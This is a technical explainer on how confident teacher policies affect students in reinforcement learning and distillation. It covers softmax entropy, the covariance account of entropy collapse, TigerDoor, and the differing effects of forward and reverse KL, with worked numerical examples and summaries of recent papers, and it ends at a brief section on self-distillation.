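# Overconfident Teachers in Reinforcement Learning: Entropy Collapse, Brittle Policies and Remedies

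## What does it mean to guide reinforcement learning with a teacher?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program to make decisions by trial and error. The program tries actions, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Programs trained this way play Atari games and Go and handle objects with robot hands, and developers of large language models now rely on the method for mathematics, coding and long tasks that require outside tools. But it uses experience inefficiently. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* that programs of the time needed up to billions of steps of practice. On a hard enough problem, an untrained program may never find a rewarded action.

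Developers often add a teacher to reinforcement learning, a second decision-maker that already does the task reasonably well. The learner, or student, copies the teacher, starts from it, or is penalized for departing from it. The teacher may be a larger model, a specialist in one subject, an earlier version of the student, or a program with information that the student lacks.

A teacher can spare a student much trial and error, but it can also pass on its certainty. If the teacher puts almost all its probability on one action in every situation, a student that copies it closely may rarely try any other action when it begins its own trial and error. Whether this does harm depends on how the student learns, how the teacher is used in training, and whether the teacher's certainty was justified.

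### Policies, logits and entropy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. The network behind a policy does not output probabilities directly. It outputs one unnormalised score per action, the logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the softmax policy, for a single state, as

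π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(b))

where θ(a) is the logit of action a and the sum runs over all actions b. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, so only the gaps between logits matter. With two actions, the gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Entropy measures how spread out a policy is. It is the average of minus the log-probability of an action, H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Three policies over two actions will serve as a running example:

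| Probabilities | Logit gap | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 2.197 | 0.325 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 6.907 | 0.008 |

The even policy has the largest entropy that two actions allow, log 2. The policy in the last row is peaked, with nearly all its probability on one action and entropy close to zero. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the usual reason for monitoring entropy, which is that a low-entropy policy is less likely to try alternatives and more likely to settle on a poor solution. In sixteen independent attempts, the 0.9/0.1 policy takes its second action at least once about 81 per cent of the time, and the 0.999/0.001 policy about 1.6 per cent of the time.

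Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 2 halves the gap between the peaked policy's logits, which changes its probabilities from 0.999/0.001 to roughly 0.969/0.031. A temperature of about 3.1 brings them to 0.9/0.1. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the policy instead, so a temperature of 0.5 turns 0.9/0.1 into 0.988/0.012. The ranking of the actions stays the same in every case.

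Researchers usually report a language model's entropy as an average over many tokens, which hides a lot of variation. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier findings that some tokens are forks, where the reasoning can take different routes, while others just continue what came before. A model can be nearly certain of most tokens and still have real alternatives at the forks.

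### How reward changes a policy

Most of the methods discussed here are policy-gradient methods. They sample actions from the current policy, then adjust the network's parameters to make actions that did better than the policy's average more probable and worse ones less probable. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the average in its state.

For a softmax policy with one state, the rule for a single logit is short. Mei and colleagues give it as

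θ(a) ← θ(a) + η · π(a) · [r(a) − r̄]

Here r(a) is the reward of action a, r̄ is the average reward under the current policy, and η is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the advantage, so each logit changes by the learning rate times the action's probability times its advantage. If the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0 under the 0.5/0.5 policy, the average reward is 0.5, so the first logit rises by 0.25η and the second falls by the same amount. In problems with many states, the change is also multiplied by a factor for how often the policy visits the state.

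This rule applies to the exact gradient, but real training estimates the gradient from samples. GRPO, a widely used method for language models, draws several responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the group average. If all of them earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Measuring the mismatch between teacher and student

To imitate a teacher, a training procedure needs a number for how far the student is from it. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, and it comes in two directions. Writing T(a) for the teacher's probability of an action and S(a) for the student's,

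forward KL = Σ_a T(a) · log[T(a) / S(a)]

reverse KL = Σ_a S(a) · log[S(a) / T(a)]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities and penalizes the student for missing actions that the teacher takes, while reverse KL averages over the student's probabilities and penalizes it for taking actions that the teacher avoids.

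In the running example, forward and reverse KL differ widely. If the teacher is the 0.999/0.001 policy and the student is the 0.5/0.5 policy, forward KL is 0.685 and reverse KL is 2.761. Reverse KL is larger because the student spends half its time on an action that the teacher almost never takes. Reverse KL gives that action a weight of 0.5, whereas forward KL gives it a weight of only 0.001. If the teacher and student exchange policies, the two KL values swap.

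Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, distinguish the direction of the KL, which affects how much entropy the student keeps, from the choice of who produces the states or texts on which teacher and student are compared. If the teacher produces them, the student sees only situations that the teacher gets into. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, point out that an almost deterministic teacher visits a relatively small fraction of all states, so a student that follows its trajectories cannot learn what the teacher would do elsewhere. If the student produces the states or texts, it gets feedback from the teacher on its own mistakes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. The teacher's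 finished solution no longer shows how to continue from there, but the teacher's probabilities at that point still might, provided the teacher is reliable after an error it would not have made itself.

### Four ways in which a teacher enters training

The oldest and simplest arrangement is a warm start, in which the student imitates first and then learns from reward. In robotics and games, the imitation stage is usually called behavioural cloning. Its counterpart for language models is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of fixed example responses, often written by a stronger model. In a more recent alternative, on-policy distillation (OPD), the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Reflection's Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters, is a current example of a warm start. According to the *Beam Model Technical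 Report* (2026), Beam's expert in agentic tasks went through SFT before four weeks of reinforcement learning with more than 100 million attempts. Distillation can also come after reward learning. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, each trained with SFT and reinforcement learning in its own domain, that serve as teachers for a single released model.

A teacher can also guide the student while it learns from reward. The training objective then combines the reward with an imitation loss, whose weight sets how much the teacher counts. In kickstarting, which Schmitt and colleagues introduced, that weight can decrease as the student improves. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a current use in small language models, where frozen specialists guide each token while automatic checkers reward the same student responses as a whole.

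In the third arrangement the teacher acts as an anchor. The student maximises

expected reward − β · KL(student ‖ reference)

which is the form that *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) sets out. The KL here is the reverse one, β sets its strength, and the reference is commonly the model as it stood after supervised training. The formula looks much like an extra imitation loss, and the practical difference lies mostly in what the second policy is for. Song and Zheng describe a penalty on drift from a reference as a limit on the student's movement, and distillation as a target for its behaviour. A student that starts as a copy of its reference pays nothing at first, whereas an outside teacher pulls on it from the first step. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls the penalty a key ingredient of current language-model pipelines, where it steadies updates and protects general abilities. It is no guarantee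 of stability: in one test with β = 0.001, which *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports, the reward still crashed to zero around step 900.

Finally, teacher and student can train together. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) trains a "guider" that sees the full state of a simulation alongside a "learner" that sees only part of it. The guider collects experience and improves by reinforcement learning, and the learner imitates it. The procedure then pulls the guider back towards the learner, which keeps its behaviour within what the learner can imitate. NVIDIA used a looser form of this idea for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Its developers distilled a set of specialist teachers into the student, trained further teachers starting from the improved student, and distilled again.

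Developers choose these ingredients separately, and the name of a stage is a poor guide to which ones it includes. For instance, the distillation stage in *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven specialist teachers but no task reward or reference penalty, while the one in *IronLLM* keeps a reward.

### Warranted certainty and overconfidence

The student's score at the end of the imitation stage does not fully predict how much reinforcement learning will add. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prepared one version of the small language model Qwen2.5-3B with SFT and another with OPD, before reinforcement learning on medical conversations. The two versions reached similar scores, but the SFT version had much lower entropy and then gained less from reinforcement learning. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) likewise found that OPD improved the final result even where its immediate benefit was small.

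SFT and OPD differ in several ways at once, and Wang and colleagues state that higher entropy alone neither guarantees better performance nor explains the difference in gains. The lost entropy may still have contributed to the smaller gain, particularly since *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many policy-gradient methods reduce entropy further as they run.

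Low entropy is also, quite often, correct. If the first of two actions always earns the reward and the second never does, the 0.999/0.001 policy is close to perfect and anything flatter is worse. Jiang and colleagues prove a general version for rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose that a question has K correct answers and M incorrect ones within the model's reach, and that the policy earns an expected reward C. Its entropy over whole answers then cannot exceed

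H_b(C) + C · log K + (1 − C) · log M

where H_b(C) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities C and 1 − C. Consider a thousand possible answers and a policy that is right 99 per cent of the time. If only one answer is correct, the bound is about 0.13 nats. If a hundred are correct, it is about 4.7. A fall in entropy during training is therefore the unavoidable price of success on the first kind of question, and on the second kind it may mean that the policy has dropped ninety-nine good answers.

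A teacher is overconfident when its certainty about an action exceeds the chance that the action is best for the student. Li and colleagues illustrate this with TigerDoor, a classic problem with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 1, and listening for the tiger first subtracts 0.1. The teacher is given the tiger's location, so it is right to open the correct door at once and give listening a near-zero probability. That probability is too low for the student, which is not given the location. If the student copies the teacher, it ends up choosing a door at random, for an average reward of 0.5, although listening first and then opening the correct door would give 0.9.

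A variant of the game removes the option of listening and gives a reward of 2 for correctly choosing the left door and 1 for correctly choosing the right. A student that copies the teacher again chooses at random and earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door earns an average of 1. The student's best policy here has zero entropy, so imitating a teacher that is certain can leave the student with too much entropy.

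Overconfidence can be measured, at least where the correct answers are known. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to its own correct and incorrect responses. Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, the correct responses generally had higher probabilities. After training, both probabilities had risen and the gap between them had narrowed, so the model was more confident but its probabilities were less useful for distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones. This effect was stronger in runs where entropy fell further. Yet entropy was a poor guide to accuracy. Over the course of training, lower entropy was associated with better results on a coding benchmark (a rank correlation of −0.89 between entropy and score) but worse results on a test of instruction-following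 (0.63).

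## Why do teachers become overconfident?

Teachers commonly become overconfident because they have already been trained with reinforcement learning, which usually lowers a policy's entropy, or because they have information the student lacks and so don't need to spread probability over several actions. Teachers cloned from demonstrations can also be overconfident in states far from their data, though this matters mostly when a penalty keeps the student's policy close to the teacher's.

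### How reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Policy-gradient training lowers a policy's entropy when its likely actions also have high advantages. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived this result for softmax policies, and Petrenko and colleagues later derived a more general version. For a small update in a single state,

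ΔH ≈ −η · Cov[log π(a), π(a) · A(a)]

Here A(a) is the advantage of action a, η is the learning rate, and Cov is the covariance over actions drawn from the current policy. The covariance is positive when actions with high log-probabilities tend to have high values of π(a) · A(a).

*CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out the derivation step by step, starting with the effect of one logit on entropy. Raising the logit of action a by a small amount changes entropy by −π(a) · [log π(a) + H] times that amount. The change is negative for likely actions, so raising their logits sharpens the policy, and positive for unlikely actions, so raising theirs flattens it. The policy gradient changes each logit by η · π(a) · A(a). Multiplying the two expressions and summing over all actions gives minus the covariance.

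Suppose a policy chooses among actions X, Y and Z with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If X earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. With a learning rate of 1, the logits change by 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. The formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.099 nats, and it actually falls by 0.102. If only Z earns the reward, the predicted and actual changes are both a rise of 0.032 nats, to three decimal places.

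| | Before | After one update, if only X pays | After one update, if only Z pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of X | 0.700 | 0.764 | 0.681 |
| Probability of Y | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.205 |
| Probability of Z | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.114 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.802 | 0.700 | 0.834 |

Entropy rises more slowly than it falls in this example because the change in Z's logit is multiplied by Z's low probability. A good action therefore gains probability slowly while it is rare.

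Sampling makes this worse because a batch can miss the best action. Suppose Z earns 2, X earns 1 and Y earns nothing. A batch of sixteen attempts misses Z about 19 per cent of the time. If such a batch contains twelve attempts at X and four at Y, scoring them against the batch average raises the probability of X to 0.761 and lowers that of Z to 0.090, although no attempt has tested Z. The next batch is therefore slightly more likely to miss Z too. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes this loop, in which each update samples from a policy that the previous update has narrowed, so the narrowing compounds. After ten updates like the one in the table where only X earns a reward, the policy is at 0.936/0.038/0.026, and a batch of sixteen misses Z about 66 per cent of the time.

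If X is the only action that earns reward, the policy is becoming certain of the correct answer. But if Z was better and the batches missed it, the teacher is mistaken by its own standards as well as the student's. This can happen because the covariance depends on how the rewarded actions compare with the others the policy has tried, so an action can do well without being the best available.

In an extreme case, a model is rewarded for its own confidence. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses one such reward, the average log-probability that the model assigns to its own response. Likely responses then have high advantages, so every update lowers entropy whether or not the responses are correct.

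In the formula, a negative covariance raises entropy, as it did when only Z was rewarded, so the formula does not support the further claim in *ENVS* that this kind of training cannot raise entropy without an explicit bonus. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that a negative covariance also raises entropy in the training of language-model agents. In the idealised model of training in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026), entropy rises before it falls if and only if the more successful strategies start with too little probability. Language models usually start reinforcement learning with some ability at the task, so their likely answers tend to be their better ones, and the covariance is positive from the start.

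### How well the account fits real training

Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout their runs, which would explain a steady fall in entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested the formula on 44 intervals between successive saved models from 11 training runs. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of them and accounted for about 94 per cent of the variation in the size of the change. Jin and colleagues concluded from theory and experiments that tokens with positive advantages, which training makes more probable, are the main cause of the collapse.

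Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UloRL*, tested a suspected cause more directly by removing it. They blamed the loss of entropy on tokens that a model has already mastered, so they trained three Qwen3 models without the tokens in correct answers that already had a probability of at least 0.99 under the model. Entropy rose in all three models, whereas it fell when the same models trained on every token. Training on these mastered tokens teaches the model little but keeps sharpening the policy.

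The training method also affects how much entropy a teacher loses. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, GRPO removed nearly 90 per cent of a model's entropy. A simpler method called RLOO, which uses each batch for only one update, removed much less. Repeated updates on the same batch make entropy fall further, but even a model trained with RLOO loses entropy when its likely answers are already its best ones.

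Some of the loss of entropy may come from rounding. GRPO and related methods limit how far one batch can change a token's probability, using the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Training software often rounds the logarithms of these probabilities to a coarse 16-bit format. Petrenko and colleagues proved that this rounding biases the ratio upwards, so that increases in probability reach the limit too early and decreases reach it too late. In one test, entropy rose instead of collapsing when they used a more precise format and corrected for the rounding. They suggest that some of the collapses in earlier papers were artefacts of numerical precision.

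The choice of training problems also affects entropy. Jin and colleagues trained models on sets of similar problems and on random sets of the same size, and the similar problems led to lower entropy in all but one comparison. Entropy also fell more on questions like those in the training set than on other kinds of question. A specialist teacher is therefore likely to be most confident in its own subject, where its confidence is also most likely to be justified.

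### Does higher reward have to cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues also found a simple relation between a model's entropy H and its test score R during training:

R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b are positive and fitted to each model. At zero entropy the formula gives a maximum score of b − a. Early reductions in entropy raise the score more than later ones. A drop from 1 nat to 0.5 adds about 1.07a, and a drop from 0.5 to zero adds about 0.65a.

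According to Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025), entropy fell by 73 per cent across eleven models in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gain in the same period. The summary also reports that a curve fitted to the first 36 updates predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1 per cent. If the relation between entropy and scores held for all training, any teacher trained to its full potential would be almost completely certain.

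Later experiments show that scores can improve without a continued loss of entropy. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever a model's entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, recovered, and then fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising. The model without the bonus improved quickly, levelled off early and finished with a lower score. Petrenko and colleagues likewise found that runs that kept more entropy during training tended to reach higher test accuracy. These results are consistent with Cui and colleagues' curve, which follows single runs without any control on entropy. Within such a run, the score rises as entropy falls, but a different run can keep more entropy and still score higher.

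Liu's idealised model suggests why the curve fits and where it might fail. In this model, training moves probability between solution strategies, starting from an equal probability for each and favouring those that succeed most often. The relation between reward and entropy is then approximately

b − R = a · e^(H/κ)

where κ depends on how many strategies have success rates close to the best. Cui and colleagues' formula is the case κ = 1, in which success rates are spread evenly just below the best one. Other tasks could have a different κ and hence a different curve. The derivation also covers only an intermediate stage of training, and Liu credits concurrent work with showing that the relation is no longer exponential at the end. The predicted maximum score at zero entropy is therefore the least secure part of the formula.

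It is also unclear how much of the change in score is due to entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites some studies in which researchers deliberately reduced entropy and performance improved, and others that attribute poor solutions to entropy loss. The evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce very certain teachers, but that a teacher can be good without being so certain.

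### A teacher that has no reason to hedge

A teacher can also be too certain for its student without having made any mistake. TigerDoor, the two-door game that Li and colleagues use, shows how. Its payoffs are:

| | Open left door | Open right door | Listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door is correct | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Right door is correct | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |

The teacher knows which row it is in, so it never listens. The student can learn the row only by listening, so its first move must follow the same probabilities in both rows.

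Suppose the student learns its first move by minimising the forward KL from the teacher, averaged over the two equally likely rows. The solution is the average of the teacher's two policies, so the student chooses a door at random. Following the teacher more closely does not help, because the teacher never demonstrates the action the student needs.

A teacher that is almost certain is hardly better. If it opens the correct door with probability 0.999 and takes each of the other two actions with probability 0.0005, its student listens about once in 2,000 games. In a batch of sixteen games, the student has less than a 1 per cent chance of listening at all.

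A player who thinks that one door has probability q of being correct earns q on average by opening it, or 0.9 by listening first, so listening is better whenever q is below 0.9. The teacher starts at q = 1 and is right to skip listening, but the student starts at 0.5 and should not copy it. Training the teacher further would not fix this, since a better teacher would listen even less.

The teacher's probabilities also do not reflect how much each success is worth. In the variant with unequal rewards, the teacher is equally certain in both rows, so a student that sees only the teacher's choices cannot learn that the left door is the better guess.

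Li and colleagues found a similar problem in larger simulated robot tasks. They hid the robots' joint speeds from the student and added noise to its other observations, while the teacher saw everything exactly. Methods that relied on a teacher trained in advance did well on only two of the tasks, and their results worsened quickly as the noise increased. The study compared scores rather than entropy, so it shows that a teacher's extra information can hurt the student, but not how much of the harm comes from the teacher's certainty.

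### Certainty after tool calls

For a language model, a worked solution in the prompt can play the same role as knowing where the tiger is. In *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much more certain such a solution makes a teacher. They used one model, Qwen3-8B, as both student and teacher. The student saw a question and its own work so far, including any tool results. The teacher saw the same text plus demonstrations of successful attempts. Because both used the same model, any difference in entropy at a given token came from the extra material in the teacher's prompt.

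Wu and colleagues analyzed about 8,000 attempts, eight at each of 1,000 questions that required searching for information. They counted how often the teacher's entropy was more than 0.3 nats below the student's. The 0.9/0.1 and 0.999/0.001 policies in the running example differ in entropy by 0.317 nats, just over this threshold.

| Distance from the last tool call | Share of tokens where the teacher's entropy was more than 0.3 nats lower |
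|---|---|
| First 10 tokens | 31% |
| 10 to 30 tokens | 72–76% |
| More than 50 tokens | 14% |

The gap between the teacher and student averaged about 0.5 nats from 10 to 30 tokens after a tool call. Wu and colleagues suggest that the teacher first processes the new search result and then starts to copy the route in the demonstrations. The words at these positions fit this explanation. Common words where the teacher was much more certain than the student included "search", "query", "found" and "Wikipedia", which are typical of the demonstrated searches. Words such as "think", "solve" and "check" were common where the teacher was no more certain than the student.

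The timing is clear, but the evidence that the teacher copies a demonstration is less direct. Words about searching are natural after a search, even without a demonstration to copy. Wu and colleagues describe the gap as a collapse in the teacher's entropy, but it can also widen because the student becomes less certain. They observed that the student's entropy rises sharply when a tool returns new information.

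The teacher's certainty may be justified, since the demonstrations show a route that worked. But the student will later work without demonstrations, and it may need to consider several ways to continue after an unexpected search result. In that case, as in TigerDoor, certainty that is justified for the teacher is wrong for the student. If the student's attempt has already left the demonstrated route, however, the step the teacher copies from the demonstration may be wrong for both. The entropy gap cannot distinguish these cases because it measures the teacher's certainty, not whether its next step would have worked.

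## How much of a teacher's confidence does the student inherit?

A student that can reproduce its teacher exactly inherits all of the teacher's confidence, whether it minimises forward or reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman also show that the two losses push the student in nearly the same direction once it is close to the teacher.

The choice of loss matters when the student differs a lot from the teacher, either because training has just begun or because the student is too small or too poorly informed to match the teacher. In the second case, forward KL leaves a fully trained student less certain than its teacher on average, while reverse KL usually leaves it more certain.

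### Why forward KL adds entropy

Researchers call forward KL mode-covering. The loss grows without limit if the student's probability for an action falls towards zero while the teacher's does not, so the student has to keep some probability on everything the teacher does. Zucchet and Linderman turned this tendency into an exact statement. Once training with forward KL has reached a stationary point, where small changes to the student no longer affect the loss,

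average student entropy = average teacher entropy + average remaining forward KL

The averages are over the states or texts used in training. KL is never negative, so the student's average entropy cannot be lower than the teacher's.

The proof considers one small change, which is to multiply all the student's logits by 1 + ε. This is a change of temperature, and any network with an ordinary softmax output can make it. Write z(a) for the student's logits and log Z for the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, so that log S(a) = z(a) − log Z. Then

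student entropy = log Z − Σ_a S(a) · z(a)

cross-entropy = log Z − Σ_a T(a) · z(a)

The cross-entropy is the average of −log S(a) under the teacher's probabilities, which equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. Multiplying the student's logits z(a) by 1 + ε changes the cross-entropy at the rate Σ_a S(a) · z(a) − Σ_a T(a) · z(a). This rate averages zero at a stationary point, so the two sums are equal on average. The student's average entropy therefore equals the average cross-entropy, which is the identity above.

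For example, suppose a student cannot tell two equally common situations apart. The teacher is undecided in the first, at 0.5/0.5, and nearly certain in the second, at 0.999/0.001. The teacher's average entropy is 0.351 nats. The student's best single policy under forward KL is the average of the teacher's two policies, about 0.75/0.25, which has an entropy of 0.563 nats. The difference of 0.212 nats equals the remaining forward KL.

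The identity holds only on average. In this example, the student is more certain than the teacher in the first situation and less certain in the second. The identity also compares the student with its teacher, not with the student's own starting point. A student that starts at 0.5/0.5 and learns to match a 0.999/0.001 teacher loses almost all of its entropy, even with forward KL.

### Does supervised fine-tuning cause overconfidence?

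Supervised fine-tuning and pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, are both forms of forward KL training that use example text in place of the teacher's probabilities. Their training loss is the cross-entropy, so the identity predicts that a fully trained model's average entropy on its training data will equal its training loss.

Zucchet and Linderman tested this prediction on OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of language models with public training data. The models ranged from 70 million to 32 billion parameters. Entropy and loss were nearly equal on the data each model had last trained on. Larger models had lower loss and therefore lower entropy. Fine-tuning lowered the entropy of the OLMo 2 models, which Zucchet and Linderman attribute to the low entropy of the fine-tuning data.

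Other researchers describe fine-tuning as a cause of overconfidence. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) write in *SED-SFT* that it often makes a model concentrate too heavily on particular response patterns. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise describes a model that already has low entropy when reinforcement learning begins.

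These observations fit the identity when the target is a fine-tuning dataset, which often has one fixed response per prompt. At each position in that response, the target gives one token a probability of 1, so its entropy is zero. The teacher's term in the identity is then zero, and the student's entropy equals the remaining KL, which is also the training loss. As the student memorises the responses, its loss and entropy fall towards zero together.

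Whether this certainty is justified depends on what the student has learned. Suppose a teacher chooses the first of two actions nine times out of ten, and the dataset records one choice for each of many similar prompts. A student that learns the general pattern gives the actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so its loss and entropy are both 0.325 nats. A student that memorises the choice for every prompt brings both close to zero. If it then gives the actions probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 on new prompts, its entropy there is 0.008 nats but its loss is 0.692. The identity does not prevent this overconfidence because it applies only to the training data. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly attributes lost variety partly to overfitting on small, curated datasets.

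With enough varied examples, fine-tuning can instead restore lost variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt match. They proved that the model's probability differs from the target's by at most the square root of the forward KL. A student with a small enough forward KL therefore cannot be much more repetitive than its target.

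They then fine-tuned four language models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models repeated answers at a median of 1.6 to 2.9 times the rate of the survey respondents. With enough data, all four came close to the human rate. They also fine-tuned the same models on human solutions to programming problems, measuring structural similarity instead of exact repetition. Some models started out more repetitive than people and some less, and fine-tuning moved the median towards the human level in both cases.

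Fine-tuning even increased the entropy of one agent. *ENVS* searched for several successful ways to continue from the same screen and trained the agent on up to three of them. The agent's actions had 1.28 bits of entropy before training and 1.64 after, compared with 0.89 for a version trained with reinforcement learning. (A bit is about 0.69 nats.) These are rough estimates from eight samples at each of 54 screens, but the increase is what the identity predicts for a target with more entropy than the original model.

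### Why reverse KL usually removes entropy

Reverse KL is mode-seeking. A student can achieve a fairly low loss by concentrating on some of the actions that the teacher favours and dropping the rest, because the loss averages over the student's own probabilities. It has two parts:

reverse KL = −Σ_a S(a) · log T(a) − H(S)

The first part of reverse KL, taken alone, is smallest when the student puts all its probability on the teacher's most likely action. The second part rewards entropy. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two parts, equally weighted, balance exactly at the teacher's own policy. Reverse KL therefore does not inherently push the student to be more certain than the teacher. The extra certainty appears when the student cannot match the teacher's policy.

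In the example of two situations that look alike to the student, the best single policy under reverse KL takes the first action with probability 0.969 and the second with probability 0.031. The second action is a reasonable choice in one situation, but the teacher almost never takes it in the other, and the heavy penalty there outweighs the benefit. If the teacher is certain in both situations but prefers opposite actions, as in TigerDoor, the student has no safe action to concentrate on. The table compares the two cases.

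| Teacher's policy in the two situations | Teacher's average entropy (nats) | Student's entropy, forward KL | Student's entropy, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/0.5 and 0.999/0.001 | 0.351 | 0.563 | 0.137 |
| 0.999/0.001 and 0.001/0.999 | 0.008 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Zucchet and Linderman observed a similar reversal in a simulated student with a single linear layer and a vocabulary of 64 tokens. The student had to learn an unrelated teacher policy for each context. With few contexts, it could match the teacher, and the direction of the KL made almost no difference. With more, reverse KL lowered the student's entropy below the teacher's. When there were too many contexts, or the teacher's probabilities were too evenly spread, reverse KL instead raised the student's entropy above the teacher's. They also proved that forward and reverse KL lead to the same student when the teacher's probabilities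 are nearly uniform in every context. In their language-model experiments, however, reverse KL never raised average entropy above the teacher's.

Reverse KL can also slow the recovery of an action that the student has nearly dropped. For the logit of action a, the two gradients are

forward KL: S(a) − T(a)

reverse KL: S(a) · [log(S(a) / T(a)) − reverse KL]

*ReTaCo* (2026) points out that as the student's probability for an action a approaches zero, the reverse KL gradient on that action's logit vanishes, while the forward KL gradient approaches −T(a), where T(a) is the teacher's probability for the action. If the teacher gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student has narrowed to 0.999 and 0.001, forward KL pushes the second action's logit up about 21 times as hard as reverse KL.

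The factor S(a) also makes a rare action slow to gain probability in reinforcement learning. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of reverse KL is exactly a policy gradient with log T(a) − log S(a) as the reward. In practice, developers often estimate this gradient from the one token that the student sampled, so a token that the student never samples gets no reward.

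### The loss matters more than who writes the text

On-policy distillation usually combines reverse KL with text written by the student. Either could cause the student's low entropy, so Zucchet and Linderman varied them separately. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on mathematics problems, with three larger Qwen3 models as teachers. For each teacher, they tried forward and reverse KL on both teacher-written and student-written text, for a total of twelve runs of 800 updates each.

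Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's. Training on its own text gave the student somewhat higher entropy, but the direction of the KL had an effect two to three times as large. The teacher's size made little difference, perhaps because all three teachers came from the same larger models and had almost the same entropy. Each combination had only one run, but the results were consistent across teachers, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

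Zhao and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion, that the direction of the KL largely determined entropy and the source of the text mattered much less. They used the same student and two of the same teachers, and averaged their training curves over three runs. The two studies are not fully independent, since Zucchet and Linderman reused the earlier study's training problems and most of its settings.

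Zhao and colleagues also found that students trained with reverse KL scored 2.45 percentage points higher on average across four mathematics benchmarks than those trained with forward KL. The lead was 3.68 points when training used the first 128 tokens of each response and 1.21 points when it used up to 4,096. In the longer runs, however, reverse KL brought entropy close to zero, and the students' responses often reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. Students trained with reverse KL were also less likely, on average, to solve a problem in at least one of several attempts. A mixture weighted towards forward KL kept most of the accuracy while avoiding the entropy collapse and the overlong responses.

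These results help explain why on-policy distillation preserved more entropy than supervised fine-tuning in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They used forward KL on the student's own text, the combination that raised entropy most in Zucchet and Linderman's runs. When Wang and colleagues tried reverse KL instead, entropy was lower at every checkpoint they measured. They calculated the two losses differently, so the KL direction may not account for the whole difference.

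A teacher's entropy also depends on the text it is continuing. A teacher that is confident in its own solutions may be very uncertain how to continue a student's garbled one. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), students were trained on text they had generated themselves, using forward KL to match Llama-3.1-8B teachers. Early in training, the teacher's entropy on that text approached 12 nats, which is close to a uniform distribution over its whole vocabulary. The forward KL was small because the student was just as uncertain. A low KL can therefore mean that a student has inherited uncertainty that the teacher would not show on its own solutions.

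### When the student becomes its own teacher

Wu and colleagues use one model as both student and teacher, which is a form of self-distillation. The student learns the extra certainty that the teacher gets from seeing a demonstration. If developers build the next teacher from the updated student, the process repeats.

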